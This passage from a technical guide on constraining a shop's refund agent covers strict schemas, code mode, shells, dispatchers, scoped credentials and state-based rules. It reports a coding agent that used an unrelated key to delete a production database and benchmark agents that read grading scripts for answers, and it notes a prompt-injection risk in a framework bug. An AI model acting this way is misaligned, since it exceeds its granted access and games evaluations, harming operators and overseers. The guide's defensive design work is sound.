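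The method also looks only one token ahead. Suppose the list contained "not_delivered" instead of "never_arrived", and a customer received a chipped teapot. The grammar allows both "not" and "damaged" as the first token. The model gives "not" a probability of 0.6, because it favours "not_as_described", which isn't on the list, and gives "damaged" 0.4. After "not", the model gives "_delivered" a probability of only 0.1, but the grammar allows no other token. The call therefore reports a missing parcel 60% of the time. The model's probabilities for the complete answers are 0.40 for "damaged" and 0.06 for "not_delivered", so "damaged" should come up 87% of the time. *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) and *The Parser Already Knows* (2026) both describe this difference between masking tokens and choosing among the model's valid answers. A developer can reduce the risk by avoiding values that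 begin like a plausible answer that isn't on the list.

For strict mode, OpenAI requires the schema to mark every field as required and to forbid additional ones, so an optional field has to accept an explicit null. If the developer leaves out the strict setting, OpenAI's Responses interface tries to convert the schema and falls back to ordinary generation when it can't. The response then shows strict as false, which is worth checking before launch. According to *Strict tool calling*, from the makers of the open-source program mistral.rs, strict mode constrains the arguments when the model calls a tool but doesn't make it call one.

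### What a valid call can still get wrong

The item numbers 4417-1 and 4471-1 are both valid strings, so strict mode accepts either one, regardless of which the customer meant. It would also accept a wrong amount if the model still supplied the amount.

*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) tested models with and without a schema constraint, using a benchmark that checks the function and its arguments. The Llama and Mistral models tested already produced the right format every time, and the constraint changed their accuracy by 0.0 percentage points. In *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata* (2026), a constraint did repair a call that had failed because the model wrote PerPage instead of perPage, but other calls fitted the schema and still contained wrong values.

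Strict mode can also make an error harder to notice. *The Constraint Tax* (2026), a study of small models, finds that constraints do harm when they turn a visible format failure into a valid but wrong decision. The harness can catch a malformed call and ask for another, but the shop may pay out on a valid call that gives the wrong reason.

The same problem arises when a developer makes the model choose from a list of tool names. *Repair, Not Improvement* (2026) points out that such a list can leave the model no way to answer that no tool applies. The shop should let the model reply in plain text or, if the shop requires a tool call, keep hand_to_person on the list.

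### Compiling rules into tools

Some errors that get past a schema break rules that code can check. In *Ontology-to-tools compilation for executable semantic constraint enforcement in LLM agents*, Zhou, Butler and colleagues (2026) generated such checks from an ontology, a formal description of the things in a field and how they can relate. Their agent reads chemistry papers about cage-like molecules and enters each recipe into a database.

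A language model first translates the ontology into Python functions, and the agent can change the database only by calling them. The model turns formal rules, such as the permitted units of temperature, into argument types and checks that run on every call. It turns the ontology's explanatory comments into guidance in the tool descriptions. In one example, a paper gives a temperature of "120 C". The tool rejects the unit "C" and returns the permitted values, "degree Celsius" and "kelvin", and the agent repeats the call with "degree Celsius".

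On 30 papers, the system had an F1 score of 0.843 for recipe steps. F1 combines the share of the system's entries that were correct with the share of correct entries that it found. Without the checks and their error messages, the score fell to 0.572, while scores for the other kinds of information hardly changed. Zhou and colleagues switched both off together, so the test doesn't show whether the agent benefited more from the blocking or from the explanations. They covered only one field and did not test what happens when the ontology changes.

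An enum in strict mode would have prevented the unit "C" without a second call. But the agent also misnumbered steps more often when it had no feedback, and the right number depends on the steps already in the database, which a fixed schema can't access. Similarly, only the code of issue_refund can check whether the shop has already refunded item 4417-1.

The shop could apply the idea on a small scale by generating the list of reasons from the file that holds its refund rules. A new reason would then appear in every definition that uses the list. Somebody should still read the output, because the translation by Yu and colleagues included a rule that blocked every tool.

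### Merging tools

OpenAI advises developers to combine functions that the model always calls in sequence. In the shop, get_refund_rules follows find_order in nearly every refund. A single tool that returned the order with the matching rules would save one request to the model, or s + d tokens in the earlier notation. It would also prevent the model from skipping the rules lookup. The shop might keep the tools separate if many customers only want to know what they ordered.

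Merging a look-up with issue_refund would be a mistake. The dispatcher could no longer allow the look-up while blocking the refund, and the model would have to request a refund before seeing the order.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *HTAA*, tested a more ambitious kind of merging, in which groups of related tools sit behind an "agent tool" that runs them and returns a summary to the planner. On a task from the ride-hailing company DiDi, which involves checking whether places on a map still exist and have correct details, Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy rose from 21.9% to 35.1%. DeepSeek's model stayed at 34.9%, and one specialised model got slightly worse. Token use fell by 15% to 51%. DiDi uses the system in production, where it handles 84.5% of cases automatically, compared with 30% for fixed rules. That version also includes a planner trained for the task, so merging alone doesn't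 account for the difference.

An agent tool adds another model that can make mistakes, and the planner receives only that model's summary. For two database lookups, an ordinary function is cheaper and more predictable.

### How many tools to declare

OpenAI suggests a soft limit of fewer than 20 functions available at the start of a turn. Every definition takes up context, and similar tools are easy to confuse. Anthropic gives the example of an agent connected to five outside services, whose 58 tools use about 55,000 tokens before the conversation begins. In its own work, Anthropic has seen definitions take up 134,000 tokens.

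A large toolset can also make a model less likely to use tools. *OSWorld-MCP* (2025), a benchmark for agents that operate a computer, found that listing all 158 of its tools made a model less likely to call them and lowered its accuracy. Shuffling the list also changed the results.

Deferred loading keeps most definitions out of the context until the model needs them. The developer marks the less common tools as deferred and gives the model a search tool. When the model searches for a term such as "courier", the provider adds the full definitions of the matching tools to the context so the model can call them. In Anthropic's example, this reduced the context before any work began from about 77,000 tokens to 8,700. The provider can still reuse its cached computation for the opening prompt, because that prompt doesn't include the deferred definitions.

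Anthropic also reports that tool search improved accuracy on large toolsets in internal tests from November 2025, from 49% to 74% for Claude Opus 4 and from 79.5% to 88.1% for the newer Opus 4.5. Opus 4.5 was more accurate without tool search and gained less from it, so current models may gain even less. The reduction in token use doesn't depend on how capable the model is.

Searching for tools takes an extra step and can fail. The search matches names and descriptions, so the model may never find a tool described only as "Execute order query". Anthropic recommends keeping the three to five most-used tools loaded. It expects tool search to be useful with ten or more tools, or when definitions exceed 10,000 tokens.

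The shop's agent has five tools and uses most of them in every refund, so it should load them all at the start. If the shop later connected the agent to its courier and its accounting software, it could defer loading those tools until the agent needs them. The shop would also have to check their descriptions for prompt injections before connecting them.

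## Deciding whether the agent may write code

In the bad run, the model tried to call run_python, a tool that the shop had never declared. Many agents have such a tool, and the shop may want one too. With it, the model can write a short program that calls several declared tools instead of requesting them one by one. Developers call this programmatic tool calling, or code mode. It can make a large task much cheaper and a small one more expensive. In its least restricted form, it also gives the agent many more actions than the developer listed.

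### How a script calls tools

With programmatic tool calling, the results go to a script instead of the context. Anthropic's *Programmatic tool calling* describes the sequence:

1. The developer marks in each tool definition whether a script may call the tool.
2. The model writes Python code in which those tools appear as ordinary functions.
3. Anthropic's software starts the code in a sandbox, an environment isolated from other systems.
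4. When the code reaches a tool function, it pauses. The harness receives a tool call, with a field stating that a script made it.
5. The harness runs the tool and returns the result to the paused code, which carries on.
6. When the code ends, the model receives only what the code printed.

Calls to the shop's own tools therefore still pass through the dispatcher. OpenAI's *Programmatic Tool Calling* describes nearly the same arrangement, with JavaScript instead of Python.

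Suppose the shop's bookkeeper asks the agent for the total of invoices 2001 to 2200, and the shop has added a tool, get_invoice, that returns one invoice. If the model requests one invoice at a time, it requests invoice 2001, receives its address, item lines, tax and total, then requests invoice 2002, and so on. After 200 calls, the context contains 200 complete invoices, and the model has to add up the totals in its own text. Requesting all 200 invoices in a single response avoids the waiting between calls, but the model still has to write 200 requests, read every invoice and do the sum.

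A script for the same task could look like this:

```
total, left_out = 0, []
for number in range(2001, 2201):
    invoice = json.loads(await get_invoice({"number": number}))
    if invoice["currency"] == "USD":
        total += invoice["total_cents"]
    else:
        left_out.append(number)
print(total / 100, left_out)
```

The harness still runs get_invoice 200 times, but the model receives one line, with the total and the invoice numbers of any in another currency. Without the currency check, the script would add euros to dollars and print a plausible total, and the model couldn't check it against the invoices because they never reach the model.

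The refund for the cracked teapot also takes several calls. But the customer's message already contains the order number and the reason, so the model can request both look-ups in one response without a script. It then has to read the results to find the teapot in the order and check whether the rules cover it. A script that went straight on to issue_refund would pay before the model had read them.

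The table compares the methods under invented but plausible assumptions. The opening request is 3,000 tokens, each invoice adds 400 (including the call), and each step of the refund adds 150. The code tool and its instructions add 2,000 tokens to every request, and a script and its output add 300.

| Task | Method | Requests to the model | Input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 invoices | One call at a time | 201 | 8.6 million |
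| 200 invoices | All calls in one response | 2 | 86,000 |
| 200 invoices | Script | 2 | 10,300 |
| Refund | One call at a time | 4 | 12,900 |
| Refund | Both look-ups in one response, then the payment | 3 | 9,750 |
| Refund | Script for the look-ups, then the payment | 3 | 15,750 |
| Refund | Everything in one script | 2 | 10,300 |

Caching would narrow the differences in price. For the invoices, the script uses about an eighth as many tokens as the next best method. For the refund, a script that makes the two look-ups costs about 60% more than direct calls. Putting the whole refund in a script costs about as much as direct calls, so the shop would gain nothing from the premature payment.

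The shop would also lose strict mode on issue_refund, because Anthropic doesn't support it for tools that a script can call. A script could then pass "cracked" as the reason, and only the dispatcher would catch it.

### The evidence for scripts

In one of Anthropic's internal tests, on a project-management benchmark with 75 tools, programmatic tool calling (letting the agent write scripts that call its tools) reduced billed input tokens by about 38% and left accuracy unchanged. On τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service conversations, scores also stayed the same, but the cost rose by about 8%. The agent in those conversations makes one or two calls per turn, one after the other, as a refund agent does.

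An independent study by Rai (2026), *Beyond Plain MCP*, helps show where the savings come from. It compared direct calls with code mode on three open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Rai pre-registered the study, writing down the hypotheses and analysis before running the final test. The study used 42 mock tools for areas such as billing, stock and staff records at an invented company, and the final test had 119 task instances. With direct calls, the model received all 42 definitions at the start. In code mode, it received only a tool for searching the catalogue and a tool for running a script, which it could use up to three times per task.

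| Model | Success, direct calls | Success, code mode | Success, code mode without descriptions of return values | Tokens per task, direct calls | Tokens per task, code mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 85.7% | 99.2% | 97.5% | 26,602 | 4,362 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 86.6% | 89.1% | 66.4% | 16,779 | 5,112 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 36.1% | 55.5% | 16.0% | 74,608 | 7,553 |

Code mode cut token use by 70% to 90%. Success clearly rose for Qwen and Nemotron, but Gemma's 2.5-point gain may be due to chance.

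Part of the saving comes from the search tool, which keeps most definitions out of the context, as deferred loading does. Rai also ran both methods with a small extra model that first picked the few relevant tools. The agent then had a short list of tools under both methods, and it still used 62% to 72% fewer tokens with scripts.

Two of the models needed descriptions of return values to write scripts well. A script has to refer to the parts of a result by name. If the definition of `get_invoice` doesn't describe what the tool returns, the model has to guess the names of fields such as `total_cents` and whether the result is one record or a list. When Rai removed these descriptions, success in code mode fell by 22.7 points for Gemma and 39.5 points for Nemotron, which left both well below their results with direct calls. Qwen lost only 1.7 points, within the margin of error. A developer who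 lets a weaker model write scripts without documenting what the tools return may make the agent worse.

The study has clear limits. The 119 instances came from only 21 templates, which Rai had also used during development. Rai wrote the descriptions by hand and tuned them on the development tasks, so ordinary documentation may help less. The tools answered instantly, and all three models ran with extended reasoning turned off. When Rai repeated the analysis with whole templates as the unit, code mode's advantage on a combined score of success, tokens and time remained clear for Qwen and Nemotron.

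Patel, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling*, tested 14 larger commercial models from OpenAI and Anthropic on 309 items from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a standard test of whether a model makes the right calls with the right arguments. Eleven models did at least as well with code. Two versions of GPT-5.6 gained 10.6 points. The other nine gained between 0 and 6.5 points, but many of those differences may be due to chance because each score has a margin of error of about four points.

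The remaining three, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4-mini, lost 20 to 27 points with code. They wrote the characters `\n` instead of an actual line break, so any script longer than one line crashed. Their losses made the average over all 14 models slightly lower with code (77.0%) than with direct calls (78.6%). The shop should test a few scripts written by its chosen model before relying on it to write them.

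The functions in this test were stubs that returned their own arguments and contacted no service. In one task, the model had to get the circumference of a circle with radius 7 from one function and pass it to another as the side of a square. The first stub returned only the radius. The model calculated the circumference itself, in a line of Python, and passed that on. A refund agent can't calculate a missing result this way, because no formula gives the price of order 4417. The test therefore shows that most current models can write correct calls in code, but not whether they can handle real results, which Rai's two weaker models had trouble with.

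Patel and colleagues also found that scripts used more tokens than direct calls up to about 26 calls, and fewer above that. At 30 calls, direct calls used 3,559 tokens and the script used 3,380. At 48 calls, they used 5,097 and 3,535. Each additional call thus added about 85 tokens when the model made it directly and about 9 when the script did, which implies that the script's instructions added a fixed overhead of about 26 × (85 − 9), or roughly 2,000 tokens.

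That is the figure assumed for the shop in the table above. The break-even point for the invoices is below 26 calls, because a real invoice is much longer than a stub's reply. Two requests with the extra instructions, plus the script, use 4,300 tokens, as many as reading 11 invoices directly.

Very large batches of direct calls can also fail. When Patel and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 5 for many calls in one response, it made every call for batches of up to 70. With 72 calls it got 75% of the test items right, and with 100 it got none right, while its scripts were still complete. GPT-5.6 Sol made 100 direct calls without omitting any. So requesting all 200 invoices in one response may not work at all with some models.

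In *Fewer Tokens, Better Action*, Si, Bi and colleagues (2026) found that scripts also helped a frontier model control simulated robots. GPT-6 Astra worked either through tool calls or through Python code with the same basic movements. Over 700 task instances, code raised success from 63.1% to 71.7%. Where both methods succeeded, code used 49% fewer requests to the model and 65% fewer input tokens. A script could try a grasp, check the result and try again without another request to the model. It also returned camera images only when the model requested them, whereas each movement made by tool call returned three. The saving therefore came partly from leaving out unneeded results, as it does with the invoices. However, the simulated robots could retry a grasp without harm, which isn't true of an agent issuing refunds.

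### The evidence of waste

An agent that can write scripts may write the same one repeatedly. *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a Purdue University study, looked for this in 1,200 trajectories of agents fixing 300 real bugs in open-source Python projects. The agents were Anthropic's Claude Code and Mini-SWE-Agent, a simple open-source agent that acts only through shell commands. The researchers ran Mini-SWE-Agent with three different models.

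They counted a script as a near-duplicate if it had at least five lines and resembled an earlier script closely enough. With A and B as the sets of lines in the two scripts, the condition was

|A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B| ≥ 0.6

that is, the lines they share make up at least 60% of all the different lines in the two. They also looked for two other kinds of waste.

| Behaviour | Claude Code, share of tasks | Claude Code, share of cost | Mini-SWE-Agent, share of tasks | Mini-SWE-Agent, share of cost |
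|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing a near-duplicate script | 21% | 1.0% | 51–68% | 7.9–9.6% |
| Reading code that the agent had already read | 64% | 5.0% | up to 92% | 7.9–11.4% |
| Running the same test again without changing the code | 50% | 0.8% | up to 83% | 3.2–5.4% |

Together, the three behaviours accounted for about 7% of the cost of Claude Code's tasks and 21% to 23% of Mini-SWE-Agent's. In one task, Claude Code wrote four test scripts of 23 to 29 lines that shared 21 lines of logic. It also ran one test eight times in the same wrong way and got the same error each time.

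Between 40% and 49% of the near-duplicates came directly after the script they resembled. The model had usually changed a few lines and rewritten the rest unchanged. Some scripts had left no file to edit because the agent had run them straight from the command line. Others were saved as files, but editing a file through shell commands is error-prone, and rewriting it can be easier.

With the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, near-duplicate scripts appeared in 21% of tasks under the Claude Code harness and 51% under Mini-SWE-Agent. Hu and colleagues attribute Claude Code's lower rate to its built-in instructions, which include "NEVER create files unless they're absolutely necessary for achieving your goal", and to its editing tool, which reports what it changed. They did not remove these features one at a time, so the effect of each is unknown.

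Guidance in the prompt reduced the waste. Hu and colleagues wrote seven general rules and tested them on 300 other tasks from two benchmarks, with the same four combinations of agent and model. Cost fell by 8% to 42% in six of the eight comparisons, and any change in the other two was within the normal variation between runs. The share of tasks solved stayed about the same, apart from a drop of 1.5 percentage points for Claude Code on one benchmark.

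One rule requires the agent to save reusable logic in a script, revise that script instead of creating numbered versions, and write inline code only for simple, one-off checks. Other rules require it to reuse what it has already read, save test output instead of rerunning the test, and try something different when repeated steps produce nothing new. The researchers tested all seven rules together, so the saving can't be credited to the rule on scripts alone.

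The researchers also had models derive rules from their own trajectories. Those rules clearly cut cost in only three of the eight comparisons, by 9% to 22%, and most of that saving disappeared once the cost of deriving the rules was included. Each set contained 23 to 41 rules, which tended to cover narrow matters, such as how to handle unusual characters in a shell command.

A refund agent has less need to write code than an agent that fixes bugs, so it will have fewer opportunities for this kind of waste. But in the bad run, the agent did waste a little effort this way when it wrote a script for a single calculation.

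### What a shell does to an allowed-action set

A script is easy to control if it can affect the outside world only through declared tools. OpenAI's runtime for scripts enforces this limit. Scripts have no direct network access or general file system, and they can't start other programs. A shell has none of these restrictions unless the developer adds them.

A shell can be defined as a single tool, say run_command, with one string as its argument. The dispatcher checks the pair (κ, i) of a tool and its input. With a shell, κ is always run_command, and i can be any program. Adding run_command to the allowed-action set therefore allows everything the machine's user account can do, including reading its files, using its stored passwords and contacting any address the network permits.

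If the shop gives its refund agent a shell on a machine that stores the key to the payment provider, the agent can pay out $500 by sending a request straight to the provider. The dispatcher allows the command because the shell is a permitted tool and the command is a valid string. The rule that get_refund_rules must come before issue_refund never applies, because the agent doesn't call issue_refund. Searching the commands for forbidden words would not help much, since a program can assemble the provider's address from pieces or read it from a file.

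The temptation to use a shell is real, because agents often do better with one. Mak, Suresh and colleagues (2026), in *Is Bash All You Need?*, a Microsoft study, compared several set-ups on office tasks, with the same models and instructions. One benchmark simulates a software company and has 174 tasks. Claude Opus 4.8 got these results on it:

| What the agent could use | Score | Cost per task |
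|---|---|---|
| 60 declared tools, called directly | 44.9% | $1.20 |
| Scripts limited to those 60 tools | 52.9% | $0.64 |
| A shell only | 69.4% | $0.37 |

GPT-5.5 also scored much higher with a shell (67.1%) than with direct calls (45.3%), but scripts limited to the declared tools gave it no advantage (45.1%). On 480 tasks from banking, consulting and law, a shell added 5 to 7 points over direct calls, and the limited scripts scored slightly lower than direct calls. The gap was widest in software engineering and almost vanished in law. The limited scripts were also error-prone, with only 65% of runs reporting success on the software-company tasks, compared with over 90% of direct calls and shell commands.

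The shell's advantage probably comes partly from allowing more actions. Mak and colleagues wrote the 60 tools to cover what the tasks needed, and the shell could reach parts of the company's systems that the tools could not.

It could also reach things nobody had intended. During development, some agents with a shell took answers from the benchmark's own grading scripts, which were in a public code repository. Others were supposed to ask simulated colleagues for information but read the files behind those colleagues instead. These shortcuts were ordinary commands, and Mak and colleagues stopped them from outside the shell by blocking network access to the repository and encrypting the files before the runs they report.

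They recommend giving the agent a shell where the developer can isolate whatever it executes, and having it write scripts over a fixed set of tools where security or compliance rules require a fixed set. An agent that analyses copies of files in a sealed environment can have a shell. The kitchenware shop's agent should not have one, because it reads messages from strangers and can move money.

### A decision rule and how to apply it

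A script is warranted if all four of these conditions hold:

1. The task needs many calls or returns long results, and code can reduce them to a short answer.
2. A fixed rule determines each step, so the model doesn't have to read one result before choosing the next call.
3. The calls only read data.
4. The tool definitions state what each tool returns.

How many calls count as "many" depends on the length of the results. For the shop's invoices, the threshold was 11 calls, by a rough estimate. Anthropic advises developers who are unsure to run a sample of their own traffic with and without scripts and compare the billed input tokens.

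The third condition follows OpenAI's advice to use direct calls by default for anything that writes data or needs approval. Scripts that fail partway are another reason for it. Suppose the agent writes a script that calls issue_refund for each of 30 orders of faulty teapots. If the script crashes at the eighteenth, the model may correct it and run it from the beginning, trying the first 17 refunds again. Slow tools cause a similar problem. In Anthropic's system, a call from a script times out after about four minutes, and Claude typically tries it again, even though the first payment may have gone through. The shop's issue_refund won't refund an item twice, but not every payment tool has such a check.

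Applied to the shop, the rule gives:

| Task | Use a script? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Refund one cracked teapot | No | Few calls, short results, and a payment |
| Add up 200 invoices | Yes | Many look-ups and one number as the answer |
| Find every order that contains a teapot from the faulty batch | Yes | Code can compare batch numbers |
| Decide which of 40 complaints describe a real defect | No | The model has to read each complaint |
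| Refund the orders from the faulty batch | Only to compile the list | The payments should be direct calls |

The most reliable way to apply the rule is to provide no code tool. Any request for run_python then fails in the dispatcher, as it did in the bad run. If the agent handles only single refunds, it has no legitimate use for a code tool.

If the agent also has bulk tasks, the shop can limit its scripts to certain tools. Both Anthropic and OpenAI have a field for this, allowed_callers, in the tool definition. In OpenAI's notation, the shop's settings would be:

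```
get_invoice     allowed_callers: ["programmatic"]
find_order      allowed_callers: ["direct", "programmatic"]
issue_refund    allowed_callers: ["direct"]
send_message    allowed_callers: ["direct"]
```

Anthropic's documentation says the field "guides" Claude towards one kind of call, which is weaker than a guarantee. The dispatcher should therefore also read the field that identifies the caller, and refuse any issue_refund call from a script. It should also count every call inside a script towards the call budget, because one request to the model can now cause 200 calls.

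For tools that the model can call either way, the system prompt has to explain when a script is warranted. OpenAI warns that a general instruction to use scripts efficiently doesn't tell the model where the boundary is. Its template names the stage of the work, the tools, the form of the result, the stopping condition and the number of retries. The shop's version might be:

```
Write a script only to add up, count or compare data from more
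than ten orders or invoices. In the script, call only find_order
and get_invoice, and use only the fields in their definitions.
Retry a failed look-up once. Print one result: the answer, how
many records you read, and the numbers of any you left out.
If the script needs a correction, change it; do not start a new
one. For everything else, call the tools directly.
```

The model may still write an unnecessary script, but the settings above keep it away from the payment tool.

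If the agent keeps writing similar scripts for a task, it is missing a tool for that task. Kim, Hsu and colleagues (2026) found in *CODESTRUCT* that, with most models, coding agents used 12% to 38% fewer tokens when they had tools for reading and editing a named function instead of general text editing. If the bookkeeper asks for a total every month, the developer can write and test the loop once and declare it as a tool, total_invoices, that takes the first and last invoice numbers. The agent then needs only one call, and the shop can remove the code tool if nothing else requires scripts.

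## Enforcing which actions are allowed at each step

The simplest way to forbid an action is to leave its tool undeclared, as when the shop removes the code tool. The shop can also restrict a request to some of the declared tools, check each call in the dispatcher, and give the tools credentials that permit only what they need.

### Limiting what the model can request

If a tool's definition is left out, the model has no information about the tool and will seldom request it. The model can still write the tool's name, as it did with run_python, and a customer could put the name of some other tool in a message. Only the dispatcher can make requests for omitted tools fail.

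An undeclared tool is unavailable for the whole run, but issue_refund should become available once the agent has read the order and the rules, and not before. The shop could leave the tool's definition out of the early requests and add it later. But tool definitions come near the start of the context, so each change to the list would invalidate the cache for nearly everything after it.

OpenAI has a setting, allowed_tools, that avoids this cost. The list of definitions stays the same in every request, and a separate field names the tools that the model may call this time. At the start of a refund, the shop would send:

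```
"tool_choice": {
  "type": "allowed_tools",
  "mode": "auto",
  "tools": [
    {"type": "function", "name": "find_order"},
    {"type": "function", "name": "get_refund_rules"},
    {"type": "function", "name": "send_message"},
    {"type": "function", "name": "hand_to_person"}
  ]
}
```

In OpenAI's auto mode, the model can call one of these tools or reply in text. In required mode, it must call at least one of them. Google's equivalent is a list called allowed_function_names. Google Cloud's *Enum FunctionCallingConfig.Types.Mode* describes one mode that forces the model to call a function from the list and another, "validated", that also permits a reply in text.

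These lists contain only tool names, so they can't prevent a refund for the wrong item. They also apply to a whole response, which may contain several calls. Once issue_refund is on the list, the model could request the same refund twice in one response. Setting OpenAI's parallel_tool_calls option to false limits each response to at most one call. The shop could use this setting just for the steps that allow issue_refund, so that the model can still request both look-ups together.

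### Checking each call in the dispatcher

The dispatcher should check every call itself, even if the provider has already restricted the tool names. It checks that the name is on the declared list, then that the arguments match the schema, because strict mode does not cover every call, and then that the call is allowed for this customer and this run.

A June 2026 bug report, *fix(agents): validate LLMAgent tool dispatch against declared tools list* (hurui200320, 2026), describes a missing check in cleveractors-core, a framework for building agents. When the model requested a tool, the framework created a temporary helper to run it and filled the helper's list of tools with whatever name the model had written. The framework compared that name with its eight built-in tools, but not with the tools the developer had declared for the agent. Even if the developer had declared only one harmless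 tool, a prompt injection could have made the agent read files, write files or send web requests.

Another contributor doubted the report because a later function already refused any name missing from two lists. The contributor wrote that this function needed only a small correction, to check one list instead of two. But the remaining list appears to be the helper's own, which contains the name the model asked for. If so, the correction would not help, because every request would pass. A dispatcher has to compare the request with a list that existed before the request arrived.

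The contributor kept the guard that hurui200320 had proposed. It collects the names of the declared tools, and if the model requests a tool that isn't among them, it returns an error to the model and lets the loop continue. The guard had to go in three places because the framework ran tools from three branches of its code. A harness that sends every call through one dispatcher needs the guard only there.

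A tool call's arguments need to be checked against the shop's records as well as the schema. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated customer who gives an order number and wants to return a camera. The agent looks up the order and discloses its details without first confirming who the customer is, even though a second language model is monitoring it for policy breaches.

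The kitchenware shop has the same problem, since anyone can type 4417. If customers log in before they write, the dispatcher can refuse find_order for any order that belongs to another account. It has to take the account number from the login, because a customer could talk the model into supplying a different one.

### Limiting what the credentials permit

A tool's code needs a key or password to reach the database or the payment provider. Those systems refuse any action the credentials don't permit, even if the dispatcher lets a bad call through. The shop can give find_order a database account that can only read orders, and issue_refund a key that can only return money to the card used for the purchase. It should store both sets of credentials where the model cannot read them.

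PocketOS, which makes reservation and payment software for car rental companies, lost its live database in April 2026 because a key gave too much access. Live Science reported the incident in *'I violated every principle I was given'*. On April 24, Cursor, a coding agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working in the company's staging environment, a test version of the software that customers don't use.

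When a credential didn't work, the agent decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider. It found a key for Railway in an unrelated file and used it. The volume belonged to the live database. One command deleted the volume and the backups in nine seconds, and Railway's system did not require confirmation. Some rental companies then had no record of customers who were arriving to collect their cars.

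Chandler (2026) reports in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* that the agent had instructions not to run destructive commands unless explicitly asked to. The layers that deal with tool names would not have helped either, because the command was an ordinary web request, which a coding agent can send from its shell, and the shell was presumably a tool it was meant to have.

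A narrower credential would have prevented the deletion. Writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab says that the key gave access to everything in the customer's account. Railway also offers keys limited to a single project, and the customer can narrow these to one environment. If the agent had held a key for only the staging environment, Railway should have refused to delete the production volume, whatever the agent had concluded. Abdelwahab concedes that the process for creating a key did not make the right choice obvious.

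Railway recovered the data and changed its system. Deletions through its programming interface now take effect after 48 hours, as they already did in its dashboard. A delay gives a person time to undo a wrong action, although it doesn't block the action. The shop could similarly hold each refund for an hour before sending it to the payment provider.

### Rules that depend on what has happened so far

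An agent may be right to issue a refund only after it has read the rules. In *Make it possible to restrict the order of tools during agent executions*, an issue filed for the website-building system Drupal, shashikanth171 complains that agents try to save content before gathering the information they need, or call a destructive tool several times. Better prompts help after some trial and error, but shashikanth171 asks for settings that make a tool run first, last, only once, or only after another tool.

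The general form of such a rule is a function of the run's state. Let s be everything the harness has on record about the run so far, and let A(s) be the set of pairs (κ, i), each a tool and its arguments, that the agent may use in that state. The dispatcher runs a call only if

(κ, i) ∈ A(s)

and updates s when the result arrives. The same function supplies the list for allowed_tools, which is every tool κ that appears in A(s) with at least one set of arguments.

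The table gives A(s) for the refund agent, for one item and one reason. It assumes that a member of staff must approve any refund above $100. "Look-ups" means find_order and get_refund_rules. The send_message tool accepts only three types of notice: question, refund_refused and refund_sent.

| State s | What the records show | A(s) | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | The agent has read neither the order nor the rules for this reason | Look-ups, question, hand_to_person | Order read, Rules read or With staff |
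| Order read | The agent has read the order but not the rules | Look-ups, question, hand_to_person | Not covered, Ready, Needs approval or With staff |
| Rules read | The agent has read the rules but not the order | Look-ups, question, hand_to_person | Not covered, Ready, Needs approval or With staff |
| Not covered | The rules exclude the item, or a member of staff has refused the refund | Look-ups, question, refund_refused, hand_to_person | With staff, or the run ends |
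| Ready | The rules cover the item and the refund is at most $100 | Look-ups, question, issue_refund, hand_to_person | Payment unconfirmed or With staff |
| Needs approval | The rules cover the item and the refund is more than $100 | Look-ups, question, hand_to_person | With staff |
| Approved | A member of staff has approved this item and this amount | Look-ups, question, issue_refund, hand_to_person | Payment unconfirmed or With staff |
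| Payment unconfirmed | The dispatcher has started the payment and has no confirmation | hand_to_person | Refunded or With staff |
| Refunded | The payment provider has confirmed the refund | Look-ups, question, refund_sent, hand_to_person | With staff, or the run ends |
| With staff | The agent has called hand_to_person | Nothing | Approved, Not covered or Refunded, as the member of staff decides, or the run ends |

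If an earlier run has already refunded the item, the state becomes Refunded as soon as the agent reads the order.

For issue_refund, the whole table reduces to one condition. With x for the item and r for the reason, (issue_refund, (x, r)) is in A(s) exactly when

read(x) ∧ read(r) ∧ ((covered(x, r) ∧ amount(x, r) ≤ 100) ∨ approved(x, r)) ∧ ¬started(x) ∧ ¬with_staff(x)

Here started(x) also includes payments made by staff or in earlier runs, and with_staff(x) is true from the hand-over until staff decide. Before they decide, the harness runs any look-up the agent has not made. Staff can approve a refund that the rules exclude. If they refuse a refund, covered and approved both become false. If they find that a payment never went through and allow another attempt, started becomes false.

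The good run passes through Start, Order read, Ready, Payment unconfirmed and Refunded. The bad run gets as far as Order read, where the dispatcher rejects its notice that a refund is on the way, because refund_sent is available only in the Refunded state. This protection is incomplete because the model writes the text of its questions and could still mention a nonexistent refund in one.

Several details decide whether the table works in practice:

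- **Where s comes from.** The dispatcher must build the state from tool results and the shop's records. If the model could set approved(x, r) by stating that a manager had agreed, a customer could set it too.
- **How long s lasts.** A customer can open a second conversation, and a state that exists only in the first one would start again from nothing. The record of payments therefore has to outlast the run.
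- **When s changes.** The dispatcher marks the payment as started before it contacts the provider. If it waited for the answer, a second call could arrive in the meantime and find the item still unpaid.

### Agent-C

A table is manageable for one kind of request, but an agent with 30 tools would need a very large one. Kamath and colleagues built a system, Agent-C, in which the developer writes separate rules instead, and a program works out what they jointly permit. The shop's rules about order and repetition would look roughly like this:

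```
Before(issue_refund(item_id = x), True,
       f: find_order(order = n), contains(output(f), x))

Before(issue_refund(reason = r), True,
       f: get_refund_rules(reason = q),
       q == r && output(f) != "error")

not Seq(issue_refund(item_id = x), True,
        issue_refund(item_id = y), x == y)
```

Before means that whenever the agent calls the first tool, it must already have called the second one, under the stated condition. Seq means that both calls occur, in that order, so the third rule forbids two refunds for the same item. There is also After, which creates an obligation for later, such as closing a file that the agent has opened. Agent-C translates each rule into first-order logic. The second one becomes

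∀t : T(t) = issue_refund ⇒ ∃t′ < t : T(t′) = get_refund_rules ∧ reason(t′) = reason(t) ∧ output(t′) ≠ error

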